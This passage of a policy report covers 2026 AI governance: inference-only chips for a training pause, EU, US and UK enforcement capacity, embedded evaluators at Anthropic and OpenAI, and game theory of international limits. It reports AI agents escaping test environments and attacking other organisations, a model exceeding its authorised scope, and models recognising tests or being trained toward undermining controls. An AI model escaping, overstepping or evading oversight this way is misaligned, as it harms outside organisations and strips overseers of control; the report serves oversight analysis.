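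Training, unlike inference, requires working out how each parameter contributed to an error and then adjusting that parameter. An inference-only chip would either restrict the operations needed for this or have an approved model's parameters built permanently into its circuits. Companies are already developing the second kind for commercial reasons. Turing Post reported in early 2026 that the start-up Taalas had raised $169 million and was demonstrating a chip made for one model. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by researchers at Chinese institutions, proposes a similar design to save energy. Such chips lose their value when a better model appears, so a pause on new models would make them more attractive.

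The plan relies on bottlenecks in the supply of chips. Fithian and Holliday, like the economist Barry Eichengreen in Mint, point out that only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that it depends on mirrors from one German company. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that monitoring a few key suppliers would be enough to prevent secret production of AI chips. Ansari warns that these bottlenecks may not last, because China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Fithian thinks China is still far from independent of foreign suppliers, but he accepts that either superpower could openly build up its own supply if it had not agreed to pause. The plan therefore assumes that both want to pause if each can verify the other's compliance.

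Introducing inference-only chips would leave existing training-capable chips in place. Until factories had made enough of the new chips, governments would have to find nearly all the old ones and verify that nobody was using them for training. Fithian acknowledges that the tools for this are still in development. The first years of the pause would therefore depend on the immature methods that the new chips are meant to make less necessary. Eichengreen and his co-authors also say that states might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips.

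The size of the remaining stock of chips matters even if everyone complies at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a different plan, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. It finds that if compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. The hardwired pause should limit this danger because it stops production of training-capable chips and gradually retires those in use.

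*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) discusses a related objection, that unused compute could build up during a pause and produce a burst of progress when it ends. Retiring the old chips would help with this too, since anyone who wanted to resume frontier training would first have to manufacture new ones. But the hardwired pause proposal would also allow "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent work under international supervision. Guards would have to keep those chips from a government that decided to leave the agreement.

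Restricting chips to inference may also not fully prevent their use in training. During reinforcement learning, inference-only chips could run a model's attempts at tasks while a small hidden stock of older chips updated its parameters. A chip with one model built into it would be less useful for this, because it could not run the updated version. A more flexible inference chip would need adversarial testing before anyone relied on it. Existing models could also become more useful during the pause if people gave them more time to reason or better software tools.

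More efficient training is the greatest threat to a ten-year pause. Eichengreen and his co-authors write that a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient, and they accept that efficiency gains would make cheating easier to hide. If efficiency doubled every year, a cheater would need about 5,000 chips after five years to match a model of today's frontier scale, and a good chip census might reveal that many missing. After ten years, about 160 chips would be enough. The case for a five-year pause is therefore much stronger than the case for a ten-year one, unless the pause itself greatly slows efficiency research.

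## Do regulators and auditors have the capacity to enforce the rules?

Chip registers and inspections achieve little unless some institution can run them. That institution needs legal power to demand evidence and act on it, skilled staff, access to models and records, and technical standards to judge them against. It also has to reach a conclusion before the model in question is out of date. Regulators and auditors in 2026 have some of these, but none has all five.

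### The European Union's late standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards bodies. If a company follows an official European standard, the law presumes that it complies. Without a standard, each company has to work out what "effective" human oversight requires, and a regulator that disagrees has to argue case by case. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline.

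The main duties on high-risk systems were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for uses such as hiring, lending and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

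The delay spares companies from rules they could not yet interpret, but people who apply for jobs or loans must wait another 16 months for the protection. The extra time helps only if the missing documents arrive. Some organisations will have to assess how a system affects fundamental rights before they use it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft template for that assessment in November 2026. The comment period ends on 15 January 2027, less than 11 months before the duty begins.

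Some prohibitions need less groundwork to enforce. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. It is far easier for an investigator to recognise such an image than to judge whether a bank's staff oversee a lending system well.

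### How the EU has used its powers over general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not stop the separate timetable for general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with yearly sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

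The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. It sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's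 *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Incident reports will therefore leave out anything the developers haven't noticed.

Some journalists, including Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, called these requests an investigation, but by December, four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company. A spokesperson said that month that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

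The AI Office may also have to argue about whether the Act covers the incidents, since it has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts rejected that reading, the office would have strong powers over models on the market but much weaker ones over the tests from which the agents escaped.

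Staffing is the other constraint. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125, but many of them worked on research, innovation and other policy. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Lawyers can draft a request for information, but checking the answer may require technical staff to repeat an experiment on a very large model. interface's *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a summary of a paper by more than 30 experts, describes current evaluations as lacking reliability and validity, and urges the AI Office and national safety institutes to do their own research on governance tools.

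### Federal and state enforcement in the United States

Koonin recounts that President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting rule for large training runs and later considered an ambitious order on frontier models. He withdrew the draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership. The June 2026 testing scheme, a reduced version of that draft, is voluntary, so CAISI, the federal testing centre, can examine a model only if the developer agrees.

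CAISI is also small. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. METR, a private charity, says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The comparison is rough because the sums cover different years and may pay for different lengths of time, but it suggests that a private charity can raise far more for this work than the federal centre has had.

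Other federal bodies can compel companies to cooperate but have no AI safety rules to enforce. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into AI laboratories. The commission can demand documents, but it enforces general consumer and competition law. To act against a dangerous practice, it would have to show that the practice was also, for instance, deceptive.

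The states have gone further. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales takes in that much in less than half an hour, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, although Koonin lists it among the laws already in effect in 2026. The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but not until 2028.

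A state can also sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a case against OpenAI in November 2026 that describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to make internal documents public and may lead to court orders as well as payments. But it usually takes years, and a judge looks at what the company has already done.

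The federal government could also take away US states' power to enforce AI rules. A December 2025 executive order seeks to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. If Congress set a weak standard that overrode state laws, it would remove the main American enforcement powers over frontier developers without replacing them.

### Expertise without powers in the United Kingdom

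The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The UK institute has no statutory power to demand access to a model, inspect a developer's records or delay a release.

Voluntary testing has the advantage that a developer may speak more openly to testers who can't fine it. But the developer also decides which version the institute sees and for how long, and a company unhappy with one report could refuse the next test. The institute therefore depends on goodwill that it is most likely to lose when its findings are bad. A legal right of access would remove this weakness, and Parliament could create one much faster than the EU could build an equally experienced technical team.

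### What auditors need to see

Governments short of staff could require developers to hire independent auditors, as Illinois plans to do. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, adds that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it.

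Auditors therefore need material from the whole process. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI covers relevant code and datasets, reinforcement learning records that include the model's reasoning and rewards, and the chance to question intermediate versions of the model. Reward records can show that training encouraged a bad habit even if the finished model hides it.

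Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, but no equivalent exists for AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers instead make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. One such claim in the OpenAI pilot is that training did not give the model an incentive to undermine its controls. This approach makes the auditor's task manageable and fits well with safety cases. But a developer may offer only the claims it expects evaluators to verify, unless a regulator or the auditor can add others.

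### The supply of auditors

By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had named six organisations as outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR works with both companies and has also looked into the agent attacks at both. Relying so much on one organisation is risky, because an evaluator with deep access to several frontier developers is an obvious target. Attackers stole a key to public models from METR in 2026 and probed its systems later that year, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

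Funding evaluators is another difficulty. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay evaluators and how they could survive as organisations. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against this kind of tie.

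Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

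Illinois would have gained little by requiring audits in 2026, because there are few experienced auditors and no agreed rules for an audit. Developers would probably have competed for the same few organisations or hired firms with no relevant skill. The 2028 start date gives auditors time to recruit and agree on methods. It is unclear whether they will be ready by then, and the pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI are the main preparation so far.

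### The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same with "employee-like access". Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced its own, on considerably different terms, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors and linked the programme to the White House accord on outside evaluation.

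| Evaluator and developer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, limited to agreed claims, models, periods and staff | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence |
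| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic has come closer to doing what it promised. It gave the METR team offices and company hardware, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove certain categories of material, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR agreed. The same article describes three tiers of access. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and SecureBio, in the lowest, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

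OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant it more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because Apollo's main argument for embedding is that severe risks can arise long before release. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the complete findings, but outsiders won't.

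OpenAI also restricts how assessors talk to its staff. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If other employees approach the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said nobody had access to the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

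Employees may hesitate to talk to auditors. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If staff are afraid, auditors who rely on interviews will lose information, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

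Even with full access, auditors face a large volume of records. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If six people each spent six hours a day reading records of an agent's work, at ten minutes a record, they would read 216 a day, or about 18,000 in four months. OpenAI's simulation of internal coding covered more than 54,000 tasks, which would take them about a year to read. If 18,000 randomly chosen records contained no serious misbehaviour, the rule of three would put the rate below about 0.017 per cent, which still allows up to about nine cases in 54,000. A small team can therefore find common faults and test a company's main claims, but it needs automated tools to search for rare faults.

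One early result suggests that outside reviewers can publicly disagree with the company that gives them access. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, part of a study for which Anthropic supplied extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after 15 July, which is slow for an early warning, though quick for an audit. METR also had no power to make Anthropic act on its findings.

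### Could this capacity be built?

Experience in other industries suggests that it could. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and they can walk through the plant and read its records without being invited. Plant operators pay fees that cover most of the commission's budget. The national banking regulator likewise charges the banks it supervises and keeps examiners at the largest ones. Compulsory fees address Venkatasubramanian's question about money, because the company pays but can't choose its inspector or threaten to stop paying.

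Placing twenty resident examiners at each of ten frontier AI developers would take 200 people. Even at $500,000 each per year, including equipment, they would cost $100 million a year, far less than those developers spend on their systems. Recruitment would be harder than funding, because the developers want the same people and can offer more. A government could start with a few experienced evaluators and train others alongside them, so a working service is more realistic by 2028 than by next spring.

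The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees carry out much of its certification work, partly because it lacks the staff. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised the agency for delegating too much. An AI regulator could become similarly dependent on developers if it relies on embedded evaluators whose access those developers control.

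Koonin sees merit in bank-style examiners for AI companies but doubts that they would have as much power as examiners have over banks. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it can't escape its supervisor and stay in business. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models.

Moving is harder than he implies. A frontier developer depends on specialist staff and huge data centres, and it could not quickly replace either. It also needs customers, and the EU's rules apply to anyone who sells a model there, which is why two California companies are answering the Commission's questions. A government could make developers more dependent on it, as banks are, by requiring a licence to sell frontier models or to use very large data centres.

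His point about publication is stronger. A developer that releases its weights gives up much of its commercial advantage, so it has reason not to release them just to avoid an inspection. But nobody can recall released weights, so supervision has to begin before a model is finished, with a duty to get approval before publishing them. Such a duty could bind companies with staff and property in the country, but developers elsewhere could still publish.

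## Will rival companies and states accept limits and keep them?

A government can license and inspect developers within its reach, but a limit on frontier training would also have to bind rivals it can't reach. Those rivals will accept a limit only if they expect to be better off with it, and keep to it only if cheating wouldn't benefit them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when each condition holds.

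### Two kinds of race

Suppose States A and B each choose whether to restrain their frontier training or race ahead. In the table, the first number in each pair is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B holds back, state A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each state gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain that the other will keep its own.

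Now suppose that racing might produce an AI that nobody can control, and that this danger lowers each state's payoff by 2 units on average whenever either races.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by restraining if B restrains (3 against 2), but still does better by racing if B races (0 against −1). This is an assurance game, in which each side wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 to A on average and racing is worth 2p, so restraint is better when p is more than one half.

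In an assurance game, inspectors can sustain an agreement just by showing each side that the other is complying, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone must also punish violations. The two tables differ only in the shared danger, so a government's view of that danger determines which game it thinks it is playing. If A thinks the danger is imaginary, it will race, and B's best reply is then to race too, however serious B believes the danger to be.

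Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is easier to sustain if the two sides face the same choice repeatedly, because each can threaten to race forever once the other cheats. In the first table, a side that cheats would gain 1 unit in the first round (4 instead of 3) and lose 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always at least one half, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. But the threat won't deter a state that expects its lead in AI to end the competition for good, and so expects no later rounds.

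### How much detection is enough

Suppose that a state has accepted a limit and is considering a secret breach. It gains G if nobody detects the breach and loses L if somebody does, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is d, the breach is worth

(1 − d)G − dL

on average. This is negative, so that cheating doesn't pay, when d is greater than G/(G + L). With G = 4 and L = 6, the chance of detection has to be more than 4/10, or 40 per cent.

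Monitoring can deter even when it is far from perfect. If inspectors had an independent 10 per cent chance each month of noticing a forbidden six-month run, they would have about a 47 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^6) of catching it before it finished.

But the threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If a secret run brought a military advantage worth 54 units instead of 4, the chance of detection would have to be more than 54/60, or 90 per cent. The calculation also assumes that detection always leads to the loss. If the other state punished only half of the breaches it detected and the cheating state otherwise kept its gain, the threshold in the original example would rise from 40 to 80 per cent.

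Amodei set a similar condition for any deal with China in his September essay. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* quotes him as saying that an agreement needs either "ironclad verifiability" or limits modest enough that a breach would not be "militarily existential". Verification makes cheating more likely to be detected, while modest limits reduce the gain from it.

### The case that states will defect

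Koonin doubts that any broad agreement could meet such a condition. On his reading of history, nations comply with agreements only when compliance demands little of them. His main example is climate policy, where the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements all achieved much less than they aimed for. Cutting emissions immediately burdens identifiable groups at home, while the benefits are distant and shared with countries that do nothing.

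Koonin expects AI to be harder still to limit, because a state that holds back also gives up advantages in intelligence, cyber operations and military planning. States would be more tempted to cheat as AI became more decisive in war. He also thinks an agreement would put democracies at a disadvantage, because their open research and independent courts would let others see whether they complied, while authoritarian states could in practice choose whether to comply.

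Koonin also argues that few countries suffered from not having nuclear weapons, whereas restraint in AI could mean slower drug development, worse weather forecasts and lower crop yields. The opponents of a limit would be oncologists, farmers and teachers, not weapons scientists, and he doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely. He thinks public anger about AI wouldn't do much to sustain a limit, because it is mostly about how organisations use AI and not about whether the United States should lead its development.

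Koonin calls these "hard constraints", but philosophers would call them soft because they can change. The climate comparison also exaggerates the problem in one respect. Each of nearly 200 countries can hope that the others will cut emissions for it, but if either party to an agreement between two AI powers left, it would lose the benefit of the other's restraint.

The argument about benefits depends on what an agreement limits and for how long. A halt to new training doesn't take away the models that doctors and farmers already use. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expected little disruption from a pause, telling the Los Angeles Times in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, "There's not going to be a material slowdown". Koonin's argument is much stronger against a ten-year pause than against a delay of a few months, because each year without better models would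 deprive people of more benefits.

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at institutions, and describes talks on global AI governance as at a standstill. It argues that China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could do so by domestic law. Many other countries care more about access to AI than about limits on it. The United Nations works by consensus, which tends to reduce an agreement to whatever the least willing member will accept.

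The point about domestic law is weak. An American law can't restrain a Chinese laboratory, which is the main reason an American government might want a treaty. The point about weights is stronger, but it counts against only one method of verification, not against others such as counting chips.

### What rivals might want from each other

Even fierce competitors can share an interest in avoiding surprises. An article in War on the Rocks, a US publication on defence and foreign policy, discusses an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would get warning of what the other was about to build and so have less reason to prepare for the worst.

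The article says this bargain makes sense if both states expect AI development to continue, if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the cost of an emergency effort to catch up is greater than the benefit of secrecy. If the leading state instead believes it can win outright, advance warning only helps its rival. An inspection system cannot create a common interest, and the article assumes that one exists without claiming to show it.

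Fear of losing control of AI could give the United States and China a different kind of common interest. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has proposed that they negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI won't escape human control. She argued that Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might control them all. If both governments agreed with her, their situation would match the second table rather than the first.

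Xi Jinping told Trump in November that their two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Trump has publicly called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. These statements are poor evidence of what either leader believes, but a government that acts on Trump's statement has no reason to accept limits for the sake of safety.

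### Why arms control agreements are rare

States sometimes fail to agree on limits even when they share an interest in restraint. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose argument is summarised in War on the Rocks, attribute this to the difficulty of monitoring. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to detect cheating, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the monitoring state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and other remote methods aren't enough and inspectors have to enter sites where forbidden and permitted work happen side by side.

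This can leave no workable agreement, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 units to each state, before counting the secrets it would expose, and a cheat faces G = 4 and L = 6, as before.

| Type of monitoring | Chance of detecting a breach | Cost of exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power meters | 25% | 1 |
| Chip counts and site visits | 50% | 2 |
| Full access to records and staff | 80% | 5 |

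Satellites and power meters detect too few breaches to deter cheating, and full access would harm each state more than the agreement would benefit it. Chip counts and site visits detect enough breaches, and the harm they do is smaller than the agreement's benefit. But if the gain from cheating rose from 4 to 9, the chance of detection would have to be more than 60 per cent to deter it. Only full access would detect breaches that reliably, and neither state would accept it.

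Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the balance is worse for some technologies than for others by looking at how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and looks like nothing else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the factory around it may hold many commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

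The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but still has no standing system for checking whether its members obey. War on the Rocks notes that technology was only part of the reason. Negotiations on a verification protocol also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Koonin adds that members have repeatedly violated both this convention and the one on chemical weapons. States may likewise readily sign limits on AI that nobody can check, and their signatures would then be little evidence that they comply.

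For an arms inspector, large-scale AI training falls somewhere between a missile silo and a fermenter that could make either vaccines or biological weapons. A cluster of thousands of chips is easy to spot, but it may serve researchers, paying customers and intelligence agencies at once. An inspector checking that a training run had stayed below a limit might also learn the laboratory's methods, how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were.

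War on the Rocks proposes monitoring that separates proof of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. In the invented example, this would reduce the drawbacks of the intrusive methods. The article accepts that it is still conjecture whether this can work against a determined state. Better AI may not help, because software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from dull-looking reports, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. A state also has to consider what its rival might learn from the stored data years later, with better tools.

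### How companies behaved in 2026

Rival companies face the same temptations as rival states. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of frontier developers, stated that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such knowledge is valuable in an assurance game, where each side holds back only if it expects the others to do the same.

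The heads of the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing his essay on 12 September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But even a company that intended to race would have good reason to endorse restraint, since it has little to lose by doing so. Delays are better evidence that a company will accept limits, because they cost it money.

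OpenAI twice halted some of its training after its agents escaped from their test environments, but resumed within weeks both times. Reuters reported in September that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic has also postponed its next model, but according to Amodei, no safety incident caused the delay. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued in the meantime and would make up for some of the lost time. Amodei also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security by January.

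These decisions show that a leading developer can withstand a pause of a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence that rivals would keep to a common limit, because each company was dealing mainly with its own problems and could restart when it liked. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to the proposals, points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading US laboratories, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead.

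Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successor, but Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The gap gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. If he considers the longer wait necessary for safety, fear of falling behind is a likely reason that Anthropic waits less than a quarter as long. Amodei argues that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

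Competition can occasionally reward caution. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and the tactic probably works better for practices that are easy to adopt than for long delays.

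### Objections to a joint slowdown

A private agreement to slow down may also be illegal. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under US antitrust law. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself but object to "collective restraint".

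An essay and some friendly replies are weak evidence of a pact, and Google's later releases make it look weaker. Still, the threat of lawsuits alleging a pact discourages companies from making the detailed commitments they would need to trust one another. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. A limit set by law would avoid this problem because companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

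Smaller developers fear that a freeze would make the leaders' advantage permanent. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models told NPR that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that if everyone stopped, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times.

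The objection is a good one against a freeze that binds every developer equally. A limit that applied only at the frontier would let Bellamy's institute catch up, but the leaders would be less willing to accept it because they would lose their advantage. The United States and China face the same problem. China has little reason to sign an agreement that preserves the American lead, and the United States has little reason to sign one that lets China catch up. Chinese state media noticed this at once. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as Tom's Hardware reports.

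Governments could also change companies' incentives without an agreement between rivals. Wachter suggests making companies more responsible for the harm their technology causes, or restricting the electricity and water that data centres use. Either measure would make it more expensive for each company to develop AI quickly, whatever the others did, though it would not affect developers abroad.

### What governments agreed

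Amodei ranked four possible agreements between the United States and its rivals from easiest to hardest, and the talks of late 2026 have so far followed that order.

| Possible agreement, easiest first | Position of the United States and China in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Agreement in principle on a different narrow use, military decisions |
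| Tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Plans to exchange testing methods |
| A speed limit on AI that improves itself | No agreement announced |
| A general slowdown or pause | No agreement announced, and Trump opposes one |

Koonin, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, also puts narrow bans first. He proposes banning lethal weapons that operate without real human control, the use of AI to design biological or chemical weapons, and AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems. In each case the harm is severe and a ban would sacrifice few benefits. His model is the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences, where inspectors have something definite to look for.

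Trump rejected broader limits from the start. In September he answered calls for a slowdown by posting "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Before a summit with Xi that month, he told reporters that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that it was voluntary. The accord may lead to better information about the companies, but it does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

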